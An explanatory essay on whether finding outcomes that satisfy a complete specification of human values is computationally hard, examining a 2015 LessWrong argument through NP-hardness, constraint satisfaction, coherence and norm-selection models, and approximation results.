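# Whether Satisfying a Complete Specification of Human Values Is Computationally Hard

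## The question and the ideas it rests on

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Some problems can be stated in a single sentence, but every known method for solving them takes so long that no computer could finish a large case. A few writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, have asked whether acting well is a problem of this kind. Even with a complete and correct description of everything humans value, an AI system would have to find a future that satisfies it, and that search might take too long for any computer.

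The argument appeared in early 2015 in a short post titled *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI* on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI. "FAI" stands for "friendly AI", an older name for an AI system that reliably acts for human good. The author began by saying that they were not a computer scientist and knew little about complexity theory, though they occasionally read articles about it. One of those articles was the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* (2011), a popular account of a conjecture by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. The conjecture concerns networks of points that must be coloured, with a constraint on the colours of each linked pair. The author was struck by a sentence in the article stating that, for some number of colours, it is "NP-hard" (a term explained below) to tell networks in which at least 99% of the constraints can be satisfied at once from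 networks in which at most 1% can.

From that sentence the author built an argument with four premises:

1. Matter and energy are limited, and so are the powers of any AI system, so nothing can satisfy human values perfectly. The most a system can do is maximise.
2. Maximising human happiness under such limits is "essentially isomorphic" to the colouring problem, which is to say that the two have the same structure. Human values are also numerous, ambiguous and even contradictory, so the real problem is probably nastier than the one computer scientists study.
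3. The colouring problem is hard even to approximate.
4. Heuristics, the rules of thumb that people fall back on when exact methods fail, are limited too, because all of them rest on inflexible assumptions.

In the conclusion, the author granted that friendly AI might still be possible, because not every instance of a complex optimisation problem is hard. In the comments, the author called the matter a potential difficulty and hoped someone would look into it further.

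Scarcity matters less to this argument than its place at the start suggests, because scarcity by itself doesn't make a problem computationally hard. A shopper with ten pounds who wants as many apples as she can get will never have all the apples she wants, but her best plan is easy to find: spend the ten pounds on apples. Nor does abundance guarantee that a problem is easy. A Sudoku grid has a complete solution by design, yet no known method always finds it quickly as the grids grow larger. The argument therefore depends on the claims that human values have the structure of the colouring problem and that the colouring problem is hard to approximate. The second claim is itself the conjecture, on which there is no firm consensus, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research*.

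The remark about ambiguous values is about a different problem, because ambiguity is a fault in a description, and a complete and correct description has no such faults. It can still contain contradictions, though. An accurate account of a person who wants both solitude and company would have to record both wants, and no outcome would fully satisfy them.

### Writing values down, pursuing them, and finding an outcome

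People who doubt that AI systems will serve human values often treat several difficulties as one. The most familiar is writing the values down. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. According to the thesis, no short program captures what humans value, and an advanced AI system with a goal simple enough for a programmer to type in would produce bad outcomes.

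The entry's main evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, adventure and a good reputation. The items do not seem to reduce to one another. A system that optimized only for happiness, and had little power to change the world, might well increase freedom, since freedom tends to make people happier. With enough power, it would find a more direct route, such as creating a great many brains set to maximum happiness, and would no longer promote freedom.

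Arbital adds a general reason to expect that human values have no short description, which is that short programs are far scarcer than long strings. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be described in 990 bytes or less. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a one-line theory of value, but it doesn't prove that such a theory is wrong, because human values are not a randomly drawn string. They have a history, and a long list of values with a common cause can have a much shorter description than the list itself.

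A second difficulty is getting a system to pursue the values once someone has written them down. In alignment research, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that a capable system can in principle pursue any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is right, a system could have access to a perfect description of human values and still pursue something else.

The 2015 argument, in the form worth examining, begins where both of these end. It assumes a complete and correct *value specification*, a description that settles how well any outcome meets human values, and a system wholly devoted to it. An *outcome* here is a way the world could turn out, including its history where the values depend on history. The system must still find a good outcome among all those it could bring about.

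Complicated values need not be computationally hard to satisfy. Suppose a list assigns a randomly chosen colour to each of a million houses. Its Kolmogorov complexity is close to the highest possible for a list of its length, because nothing much shorter reproduces it. Yet a painter can satisfy it in a million steps by working down the list. A short specification, on the other hand, can be hard to satisfy. The rule "visit every town on the map once and come home by the shortest route" fits on one line, but no known method finds the shortest route quickly for every map.

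Arbital's entry has a more extreme example of a short description that requires a lot of computing. It describes a hypothetical Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with only about a hundred states, which identifies human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories. The machine creates and discards a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. Unlike in the traveller's problem, this computing goes into working out what the values are, before any search for an outcome begins. The example still confirms that the length of a description and the amount of computing it requires are separate quantities, and it comes from people who think human values are very complex.

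The length of Frankena's list is therefore weak evidence of how hard the search is. The houses are easy to paint because each demand concerns only one house. If neighbouring houses had to differ, certain streets had to match and green paint were limited, the painter could no longer choose each house's colour separately. The difficulty of the search depends on how far meeting one demand interferes with meeting another.

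### Meeting every demand, meeting enough of them, and doing best

The difficulty of a search also depends on what counts as success. Suppose a host has two tables and a list of pairs of guests who have quarrelled, and wants to seat the two guests in each pair at different tables.

If the host insists on separating every pair of guests who have quarrelled, it is easy to find out whether two tables are enough. The host seats one guest at the first table, everyone she has quarrelled with at the second, everyone those guests have quarrelled with at the first, and so on, starting again with any guest the chain has not reached. Either everyone finds a seat, or two guests who have quarrelled must share a table, in which case no seating works.

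The host might instead settle for a threshold, such as separating at least half of the pairs. This is also easy, and it is always possible. The host takes the guests in any order and seats each one at the table where fewer of their enemies are already sitting. Each guest is then apart from at least half of the enemies who sat down earlier, so at least half of all the pairs end up apart.

Or the host might want the seating that separates as many quarrelling pairs as possible when it is impossible to separate them all. Computer scientists call this problem Max-Cut, and nobody has found a method that solves it quickly for every guest list. Even with the same guests and quarrels, changing the standard of success can turn an afternoon's work into a problem too hard for a computer to solve in practice.

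However, meeting a threshold is about as hard as maximising when the threshold may be right at the limit of what is possible. Suppose someone could quickly answer the question "can the host separate at least *k* pairs?" for every number *k*. With a list of 1,000 pairs, ten such questions would be enough to find the highest achievable number, because each answer halves the remaining range. The threshold of one half is easy because every guest list can reach it.

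The 2015 post goes directly from the claim that perfect satisfaction is impossible to the task of maximising. It skips the option of an outcome that is good enough, and excluding that option requires an argument.

### A salad bar with thirty ingredients

An example from machine ethics, the field that studies how to build moral conduct into machines, illustrates how a search can become unmanageable. A customer at a salad bar knows how much she likes each ingredient alone. She could take everything she likes and leave the rest, making one decision per ingredient. A bar with 1,000 ingredients would require 1,000 decisions, so this method stays manageable as the number of ingredients grows.

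It also puts sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. She rates each above nine out of ten, but finds them revolting together. Since she can't always predict how a combination will taste from its ingredients, she decides to imagine every possible salad and choose the best. Each ingredient is either in or out, so *n* ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 salads, not counting the empty bowl. With 30 ingredients, there are 1,073,741,823 salads, and imagining one a second would take her about 34 years.

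| Ingredients | Possible salads | At one a second | At a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.07 × 10⁹ | 34 years | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 36 million years | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years | 37 years |

Faster hardware helps little. A taster who works a billion times faster can handle only about thirty more ingredients in the same time. For this reason, complexity theorists count steps rather than seconds. A computer from the 1960s and a new one take the same number of steps if they follow the same method, and how quickly that number grows with the size of the problem determines how large a problem either can solve.

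The reason she must try every salad depends on how her tastes are specified. Suppose first that they follow no pattern, as if someone had filled in a table with an arbitrary score for each salad. Unless she finds a perfect score early, she cannot skip even one salad, because the one she skipped might be the best. This can be proved without any conjecture. The case is rather special, though, because the table for 60 ingredients would have more than a billion billion entries, too many for anyone to write out.

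Suppose instead that the tastes come from a short formula that gives each ingredient a score and each pair of ingredients a bonus or penalty. For 30 ingredients, that takes 30 scores and 435 pair adjustments, and these 465 numbers fit on a page. The taste of any salad is the sum of the numbers that apply to it. There are still about a billion salads, but the argument from the skipped salad no longer works, because the page already contains information about every one of them. Perhaps a clever method could use the 465 numbers to find the best salad without checking all billion. The theory of NP-hardness addresses whether such shortcuts exist.

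A value specification has to be of the compact kind. It may be very long, as Arbital's entry suggests, but it cannot be a table with a line for every possible outcome. The number of outcomes is therefore not enough to prove that the search is hopeless. The painter with a million houses had more possible colourings than there are atoms in the universe, by a wide margin, and still found a solution easily.

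### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

Theorists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in *polynomial time*. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. For 60 ingredients, *n*³ is 216,000, while the exhaustive search has to check 1.15 × 10¹⁸ salads. This definition has served well as a rough guide, though it is imperfect. A method that needs *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to be useful, and some exponential methods are fast at every input size that matters in practice. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time.

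*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. "Is there a salad that scores at least 40?" is such a problem when the tastes come from the compact recipe. Any salad that scores at least 40 proves that the answer is yes, and checking it takes a few hundred additions. No comparably short proof is known for a no answer, or for the claim that a particular salad is the *best* one. Adding up a salad's score shows how good it is, but not whether another salad is better.

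Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. It dates from 1971, and the Simons Foundation article credits it with setting the ground rules of the field. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that the classes differ, which would mean that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method solves an NP-hard problem correctly in all cases. An *instance* of a problem is one particular case, such as one guest list or one salad bar. The sentence that prompted the 2015 post glosses "NP-hard" as "effectively impossible", which is fair for the hardest instances of a problem but may be quite wrong for a given one.

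Theorists establish that a problem is NP-hard by means of a *reduction*, an efficient translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another. The host's seating problem can be translated into the salad problem. Each guest becomes an ingredient, which is in the salad if the guest sits at the first table and left out if the guest sits at the second. Each ingredient's taste equals the number of quarrels its guest has had, and each pair who have quarrelled carries a penalty of 2 if both are in the salad. If both guests in a quarrel are in, the quarrel adds 1 for each of them and subtracts 2, for a total of 0. If both are out, it adds 0, and if exactly one is in, it adds 1. The taste of the salad therefore equals the number of quarrelling pairs that the seating keeps apart, so finding the best salad also finds the best seating.

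A quick method for finding the best salad would therefore also solve Max-Cut quickly. Since Max-Cut is NP-hard, the salad problem is too, even though its recipe fits on a page. To show that a new problem is hard, one has to express every instance of a known hard problem as an instance of the new one. Translating in the other direction, by describing a salad as a seating plan, would show only that a method for seating guests can also make salads. This isn't evidence that the salad problem is hard, because easy problems can often be translated into hard ones.

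*The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI* uses the words "essentially isomorphic" but does not supply the proof needed to meet this standard. A reduction would have to turn any network in the colouring problem into a situation and a value specification whose best outcome reveals the best colouring. The post has no such construction, and a commenter objected that "This sorta feels like a coloring problem" is not enough to show intractability on the instances people care about. The objection is sound, but it leaves open whether someone could supply the missing reduction.

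Work on planning and ethics also repeatedly uses the class *PSPACE*, which contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The customer who works through every salad is slow, but she needs to remember only the salad in front of her and the best one so far. A computer can likewise solve any problem in NP by trying every possible proof and reusing the same memory, so PSPACE contains all of NP. The hardest problems in PSPACE, called *PSPACE-complete*, include many questions about whether the first player in a game can force a win, whatever the opponent does. A winning strategy needs an answer to every possible reply and may be far too long to write out, so there is no obvious short proof to check.

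That is closer to the position of an agent in the world than the salad bar is. The agent has to reach an outcome through a series of actions rather than choosing it directly, and chance and other people's actions also affect the result. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than anything in NP, but this too is unproven, and nobody has ruled out that P, NP and PSPACE are all the same class.

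## Whether meeting human values is a constraint satisfaction problem

The colouring problem in the 2015 argument belongs to a large family called *constraint satisfaction problems*, or CSPs. Saying that human values share its structure makes two claims, that the search for a good outcome is a CSP and that it is one of the hard ones. The 2015 post treats these as one claim, but they need different kinds of support.

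### Variables, options and constraints

An instance of a CSP has three parts:

- a finite list of *variables*, x₁, …, xₙ
- for each variable a *domain*, the finite set of options open to it (textbooks call the options "values", but that word has another use here)
- a list of *constraints*, each of which is a rule about some of the variables that allows certain combinations of options and forbids the rest

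An *assignment* gives every variable one option from its domain. The task is to find an assignment that satisfies every constraint, or to show that none exists.

Suppose a town council owns three building sites in a row, and each must become a school, a workshop or a park. The town needs at least one school and at least one workshop, but workshops are noisy, so none can be next to a school. The three sites are the variables, each with three options, so there are 27 possible assignments. There are four constraints. One requires a school, one requires a workshop, and the other two forbid a school next to a workshop, one for each pair of neighbouring sites. Twelve assignments include both a school and a workshop, but ten of those put a school next to a workshop. The two that satisfy every constraint are school–park–workshop and its mirror image.

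In a *weighted* CSP, each constraint *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ that reflects how much it matters. The task is to find the assignment *a* with the greatest total weight of satisfied constraints:

W(a) = Σⱼ wⱼ · sⱼ(a)

Here sⱼ(a) is 1 if the assignment satisfies constraint *j* and 0 if it doesn't. In Max-CSP, all the weights are equal. In a more general version, each constraint can have any score for each combination of values its variables take. The salad bar was a problem of this kind, with a yes-or-no variable for each ingredient and scores for single ingredients and for pairs.

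Weights are useful when the constraints cannot all hold. Suppose the people who live beside the first site want a park there, so no plan now satisfies everyone. Let the school have a weight of 5, the park at the first site 4 and the workshop 3. Let the two rules against noisy neighbours both have a weight of 2 or both have a weight of 4.

| Plan | Total if each noise rule weighs 2 | Total if each noise rule weighs 4 |
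|---|---|---|
| School, park, workshop | 12 | 16 |
| Park, school, workshop | 14 | 16 |
| Park, school, park | 13 | 17 |

The council should put the school and the workshop side by side under the lower weight, but give up the workshop under the higher one. A complete and correct value specification would contain the right weights.

### Fitting human values into this form

The council's variables are easy to name because the council decides what goes on each site. Nobody has listed the variables for human values. They might be physical facts, such as what occupies each small region of space at each moment. They might be facts about people, such as whether one person is healthy or whether two others are friends. Or they might be the actions open to the AI system, which are the only things it sets directly.

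A single model can include all of these by dividing time into steps, with variables for the state of the world and the system's action at each step. Some constraints forbid any state that could not follow from the previous state and action, given the laws of nature and the limits on resources. Those limits represent scarcity, the first premise of the 2015 argument. Other constraints express what people value. The model assumes that each action has a definite result. If chance or other people's choices affect the result, the problem is closer to the games associated with PSPACE than to an ordinary CSP.

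Some moral demands look like strict constraints. A person who holds that torture is wrong whatever the benefits will rule out every outcome that contains it. For most items on Frankena's list, such as friendship and beauty, more is usually better, and no amount is obviously enough to satisfy a constraint. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, remark that moral values are often very high ideals that people can seldom achieve perfectly. Weights suit such ideals better than strict rules do. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note that different people may weigh the same moral values differently, but a complete value specification already includes the weights to use.

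Decision theorists often describe an agent's values more generally, by a *utility function* that assigns a number to every possible history. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates the usual argument for this with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste time taking taxis around the three cities in a loop. To avoid such loops, an agent needs a consistent ordering of outcomes. The argument doesn't establish which ordering the agent should have, or give any reason to think that the ordering breaks up into separate parts.

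Describing human values as a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) tells us little unless the values break up into many parts that each involve only a few variables. Any utility function over a finite set of histories is trivially a weighted CSP, with a single constraint that covers every variable and gives each history its score. That constraint may be as unwieldy as a table listing a score for every history.

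Some values can be split into parts that each involve only one or two people. One person's health depends mainly on facts about that person. Income inequality involves everybody, but a common measure of it adds up the differences in income between each pair of people. This doesn't work for a value like the survival of a language, which requires that someone go on speaking it and can't be checked one pair of people at a time. The council's demand for a school on at least one of the three sites has the same form. Many people also care about the order of events in a life, and would rather have one that improves than one with the same days in reverse. A sum over separate days would be the same for both lives.

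However, a general method can break up even these values, provided that a computer can work out in polynomial time how good an outcome is. The computer does this in small steps, each of which combines one or two stored bits into a new one. A modeller can add a variable for every stored bit and a constraint for every step, which holds if the new bit is correct given the earlier ones. A last constraint requires the final result to be "good enough". Each constraint then involves at most three variables, and any assignment that satisfies them all describes a good enough outcome together with the calculation that proves it. The same idea underlies the 1971 theorem that began the theory of NP-hardness.

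So the search for a good enough outcome is a CSP if outcomes can be judged quickly. But the same construction works for painting houses or sorting a list of names, so it doesn't support the second claim, that the CSP is hard. Supporting that claim requires specifying the constraints. Two groups of researchers have built models precise enough to prove results about.

### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

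Philosophers have long said that a person's beliefs, goals or principles should cohere, without saying exactly what that means. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, gave a precise definition. A person sorts a set of elements, such as propositions or goals, into an accepted set and a rejected set. A positive constraint links two elements that fit together, and it is satisfied if both end up in the same set. A negative constraint links two elements that clash, and it is satisfied if they end up in different sets. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division is the one with the greatest total weight of satisfied constraints. This is a weighted CSP in which each element is a variable with two possible values and each constraint involves two variables.

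Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent division is NP-hard by translating Max-Cut into it. One translation makes each guest at the host's party an element and each quarrel a negative constraint with a weight of 1. Accepted guests sit at one table and rejected guests at the other, so the total weight of the satisfied constraints equals the number of quarrelling pairs that the seating separates.

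The problem is hard because it combines negative constraints with the requirement to satisfy as many constraints as possible. If all the constraints were positive, accepting every element would satisfy them. If the constraints are mixed but can all be satisfied together, a simple method quickly finds a solution. It follows chains of constraints from one element to the next, accepting or rejecting positively linked elements together and accepting only one of each negatively linked pair. The proof holds however many kinds of value the elements represent.

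Thagard and Verbeurgt also tested several practical methods. Their neural-network programs are not guaranteed to find the best division, but on the cases they compared, these programs matched the results of a method that guarantees about 88% of the greatest possible weight. One program handled networks with more than 400 elements and 10,000 links, and always reached an answer in fewer than 200 rounds of updating.

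A decision with a high coherence score isn't always sensible, as a variation on one of their examples shows. A traveller is choosing between Paris and London, and cannot visit both on the dates she has. She would like to see the Louvre, in Paris, and some old friends, who live in both cities. The four elements are the two trips and the two goals. Paris has a positive constraint with each goal, London has one only with seeing the friends, and a negative constraint links the two cities. No division satisfies all four constraints. If they have equal weights, six of the sixteen possible divisions tie for the best score, with three constraints satisfied. These six include going to Paris for both goals, "going" to both cities at once, and staying at home and giving up both goals.

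Each constraint depends only on whether two elements end up together or apart, so swapping the accepted and rejected sets leaves the score unchanged, and accepting everything ties with rejecting everything. A model of values therefore also needs something that favours accepting some elements. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe scientific reasoning this way, giving priority to the results of observation and experiment. If the traveller gets an extra point for each goal she accepts, and the clash between the cities counts double, Paris with both goals becomes the single best plan.

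They apply the model to ethics in two ways, and only the second resembles the search for an outcome. In ethical justification, the elements are principles and particular judgments, and the constraints record which of them support or contradict one another. Finding the most coherent set means deciding what to value. If that is hard, then writing the value specification is hard, but the present argument assumes someone has already written it. In practical reasoning, the elements are actions and goals, and an action has a positive constraint with any goal it helps to achieve. Millgram and Thagard (1996), in *Deliberative coherence*, turned this version into a computer program for choosing plans. Their version still differs from the search for an outcome because it lets the planner give up a goal that doesn't fit the others, which an AI system working from a fixed specification cannot do.

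Thagard later argued that ethical judgments depend on several kinds of coherence, including how well a judgment fits a person's plans, deductions from principles, analogies and explanations of the facts. A broader model of this kind is at least as hard to solve if it can still express the original problem. The original problem handles only clashes between pairs, so it cannot directly record that three demands are jointly impossible when any two of them are compatible. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe constraints on more than two elements as computationally very difficult.

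The philosopher Elijah Millgram conjectured in 1991, before the proof, that maximising coherence was intractable. Although he worked on the approach with Thagard, he has since questioned how far such methods can go in ethics. Thagard and Verbeurgt count reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they agree, as a search for coherence. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (Millgram, 2014) argues that it is a mistake to treat equilibrium and coherence as the same. A political party may change its platform to keep one faction from leaving, then change it again to keep another, until nobody wants to leave. The platform is then in equilibrium, but no one should expect it to be coherent.

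Millgram adds that if people usually have to settle for "nth-best" theories, this matters more in some domains than in others. The traveller's tied plans suggest why it might matter in ethics. A second-best grammar may classify a few sentences wrongly, but under two plans with equal coherence scores, she could go to different cities or not travel at all.

### Choosing norms by the values they promote

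A second group of models comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which many people or programs act under shared rules. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) considers an authority that must choose which norms to enact from a list of candidates. Each candidate norm is a variable with two possible values, enacted or omitted.

Some norms should not be enacted together. At an airport, letting all passengers cross the border freely is incompatible with requiring them all to register their passports. Passport registration and an entry form with the same information are substitutes, so the authority choosing the norms needs at most one of them. An entry form for everyone makes a form for foreign visitors redundant. The authority wants to enact as many of the proposed norms as it can within these constraints and a budget.

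Serramia and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard by a reduction from another NP-hard problem, finding the largest *independent set* in a network. An independent set is a collection of points with no link between any two of them. The proof turns each point into a norm and each link into an incompatibility, so the largest set of compatible norms corresponds to the largest independent set. The proof requires that cost matter only as a limit on spending. If the authority cared equally about saving money, each extra norm would add as much cost as benefit under the costs used in the proof, and the largest set would have no advantage.

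An incompatibility between norms is more lenient than a negative constraint between elements, because the authority may omit both norms. If avoiding conflicts were the only requirement, the problem would be trivial, since an empty rulebook has none. The problem becomes hard because each norm is worth having, so the authority wants to include as many as the conflicts allow.

This proof does not use moral values, which Serramia and colleagues add afterwards as weights. They give each norm a number between −1 and 1 for how far it promotes or demotes each value, and values that society prefers count for more. The authority adds up the results for all the norms it enacts, and balances the total against the number of proposals it covers and their cost. Without conflicts or a budget, this would be as easy as painting the houses, because the authority could consider each norm separately and enact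 it if its score was positive.

A tight budget can cause difficulty even if the norms never conflict. Choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a fixed budget, when the items differ in cost and worth, is the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard. This qualifies what the example of the shopper and her apples suggests about scarcity, since a budget adds no difficulty if all the items are alike but can make the exact best choice hard to find if they are not. Knapsack is among the milder NP-hard problems, though, and a standard method solves it quickly if the budget is a reasonably small whole number.

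The experiments by Serramia and colleagues also suggest that the values themselves add little to the difficulty. The researchers ran CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, on randomly generated problems using an ordinary desktop computer. The hardest settings had no norms that made others redundant, which left more incompatibilities to handle. The median times in these settings were as follows:

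| Candidate norms | Without values | With randomly assigned values |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.67 seconds | 1.67 seconds |
| 1,000 | 6.28 seconds | 6.82 seconds |
| 5,000 | 199.39 seconds | 227.27 seconds |

In some settings with 5,000 norms, adding values made the problem slightly quicker to solve, because the program could discard norms that supported only unpopular values. The problems were randomly generated, so these solving times don't contradict the proof, which concerns the hardest cases. But the problem sizes are realistic for lawmaking. By November 2017, a French website that invites citizens to help write laws had received 1,411 proposals in 11 consultations.

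The 2018 model takes as given a number for how much each norm promotes each value. Serramia and colleagues derived these numbers in their 2023 paper from judgments about actions. For each value, an action has two scores, one for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and one for how praiseworthy it is to skip it. An obligation to perform the action promotes the value by half the difference between the two scores. A prohibition has the same effect with the opposite sign, and a permission has some fraction of an obligation's effect.

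One example concerns litter on a path. Picking up litter that is in the way scores 0.8 for civility and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to pick it up promotes civility by 0.4. Picking it up also takes time, so the obligation scores −0.5 for timeliness. If civility counts twice as much as timeliness, the obligation's total score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to pick up all litter in sight has a total score of 0, and permission to kick litter aside has a total of −1. At most one of these norms can be adopted, so the best choice is to require people to pick up litter that is in their way.

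In general, Serramia and colleagues choose the set of norms Ω with the greatest alignment score

va(Ω) = Σₙ Σᵥ κ(v, n) · r(v)

where the sums run over the norms in the set and over all the values, κ(v, n) is how far norm *n* promotes value *v*, and r(v) is how much that value matters. The translation from independent sets still works here. It needs only a single value and a list of obligations that all promote it equally, some of which are incompatible. A society that cared about nothing but civility could therefore face an NP-hard choice of laws. The 2015 post treats the number of human values as a reason to expect a harder problem, but in these models it is the conflicts between rules that cause the hardness.

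The models make an important simplification by fixing each norm's contribution to each value, whatever other norms are in force. In reality, a speed limit promotes safety less if another law has already removed most cars from the road. Such interactions would bring the values themselves into the constraints, as the bonuses and penalties for pairs did in the salad bar example.

Not everyone combines the values into one score. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar work from preferences among values. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) keeps the values separate as several objectives, some of them incompatible, and searches for good sets of norms with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions. This search produces a range of possible compromises, and a complete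 value specification would have to determine which is best.

### What a proof of hardness has to translate

Being able to write the satisfaction of human values as a CSP doesn't make it hard. Even with forty sites in a row, the council can easily satisfy its original demands by building a school, a park and a workshop on the first three sites and parks on the rest. As with the salads, proving hardness requires translating in the other direction, from every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of satisfying human values.

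Translating a network-colouring problem into a problem of satisfying values is easy if the translator may choose the values as well as the situation. For any network, the translator can posit a being whose only desire is to have it coloured with as few broken constraints as possible. Satisfying that being's values is exactly as hard as colouring the network that way, so no quick method can satisfy every conceivable value specification unless P equals NP. But human values are one particular specification, and few humans care about colouring networks, so this result doesn't show that human values are hard to satisfy.

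A more relevant proof, which is also possible, keeps human values fixed and varies only the situation. Suppose a rescuer must divide evacuees between two shelters for one night, and knows that certain pairs will fight if they share a shelter. All the fights would be equally bad, and nothing else depends on who sleeps where. The proof assumes that fewer fights are better, which is true on almost any account of human values. The best division therefore separates as many hostile pairs as possible, which is Max-Cut again. Every instance of Max-Cut corresponds to some such night, so finding the best outcome in every possible situation is NP-hard, even when human values are fixed and perfectly specified.

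This supplies a reduction of the kind the 2015 post lacked, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the post's. The rescuer's problem contains no deep conflict between values, and would be just as hard if people cared only about avoiding fights. If she fails to find the best division, a few more people will fight than necessary. The reduction also doesn't show how often an AI system would face such a situation, or whether the hard part would affect anything important.

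### The objections in the 2015 discussion

One commenter on the post compared the argument to a misuse of Rice's theorem. The theorem is that no general method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some people have concluded that nobody could prove an AI system friendly. The commenter pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that nobody can prove that any program stops running. No method can settle that question for all programs, but it is easy to write one that provably stops. Likewise, it may be NP-hard to sort all networks by how many constraints they can satisfy, yet easy to find some network in which nearly all the constraints can hold.

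The objection defeats any argument that infers the impossibility of friendly AI directly from NP-hardness. But the comparison isn't exact. A programmer who wants a proof can choose a program that is easy to reason about, whereas an AI system that acts on human values has to deal with whatever situation it is in, although it might be able to steer towards simpler ones.

The author responded by pointing to an earlier reply to another commenter, who had called the comparison with colouring bold and observed that people do manage to optimise things. The author had replied that humans rarely optimise, and that they notice when a plan would turn out badly and revise their criteria. The author argued that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, this will not work in complex cases with many constraints, and only weak intuitions about what is good enough will remain. When that commenter mentioned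 engines and novels, which people create without trying every possibility, the author answered that an AI system would be searching a much larger space with no established criteria. This answer moves away from the argument worth examining, since an AI system with a complete value specification already has its criteria, and a larger space isn't necessarily harder to search.

The commenter who raised Rice's theorem also asked why the argument would not apply equally to operating systems, which people manage to build even though they must satisfy a complicated set of constraints. The author replied that making an operating system is easy and deciding which one to use is harder, but that even this choice is simple compared with choosing a future. There are far fewer operating systems than possible futures, the choice involves fewer trade-offs, and it is easier to tell whether an operating system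 is fast than whether a universe is just. The author thought that if two AI systems produced different futures, it would be very hard to tell which had done better unless one had failed spectacularly.

Most of this concerns how hard it is to judge an outcome, which is a separate problem from finding one. The point about trade-offs is more relevant, because conflicts between demands made the coherence and norm problems hard. But operating systems involve such problems too. The compiler that translates an operating system into machine instructions has to choose which quantities to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots. Two quantities in use at the same time can't share a slot, so filling the slots amounts to colouring a network, which is NP-hard in general. Compilers use rules of thumb and move whatever doesn't fit into slower memory, so the resulting program may run a little more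 slowly than the best possible one.

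## Whether getting close is also hard

Compilers produce usable code without finding the best way to fill their storage slots, and an AI system might likewise accept an outcome close to the best. Few people would worry about a system that achieved 99% of what was possible. NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out a fast method that always finds a near-best outcome.

For about two decades after the P versus NP question appeared, many computer scientists expected approximate solutions to be easier to find than exact ones, which was right for some problems but badly wrong for others. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton told the Simons Foundation that this intuition came from the large number of techniques one could try on a problem.

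The usual measure of closeness is the *approximation ratio*. A method for a maximisation problem has a ratio of α if, on every instance,

score found ≥ α × best possible score

For a minimisation problem the ratio is above 1, so a "factor of 2" means that the solution's value is at most twice the minimum. The ratio must hold on every instance, so a method that is nearly perfect on a million instances but scores a tenth of the optimum on one more has a ratio no better than 0.1. The host's quick method has a ratio of one half, because it separates at least half of the quarrelling pairs and the best seating can at most separate all of them.

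### How much a quick method can guarantee

Suppose the town council has a long list of possible projects. Each resident picks three different projects and, for each one, wishes either that the council builds it or that it doesn't. A resident is content if at least one wish comes true. If the council tosses a coin for each project, a resident's three wishes all fail with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, so on average 7/8 of the residents are content.

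The council doesn't need to flip a coin. It can decide the projects one at a time, each time choosing the option that would please more residents on average if coin flips decided the rest. That average never falls, so the final plan pleases at least 7/8 of the residents.

This problem is Max-3-SAT. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above the coin's 7/8 is NP-hard, even for towns in which some plan would please everyone. Khot (2014), in *Hardness of Approximation*, explains that anyone with a quick method for beating a threshold like this could use it to find exact optimal solutions.

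In 1994 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method for Max-Cut that does better than tossing a coin, with a ratio of about 0.878. It places each guest at a point on a sphere, usually in many dimensions, so that quarrelling guests are as far apart as possible overall. Finding these positions is a *semidefinite program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The method then cuts the sphere in half at random through its centre, and the guests in each half share a table.

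If two quarrelling guests are at an angle θ as seen from the centre, the random slice separates them with probability θ/π, and the pair contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the semidefinite program's total. The number 0.878 is approximately the lowest ratio of that probability to that contribution, reached at an angle of about 134 degrees. The program's total is at least as high as the best seating's, because a real seating is the special case in which every guest stands at one of two opposite points.

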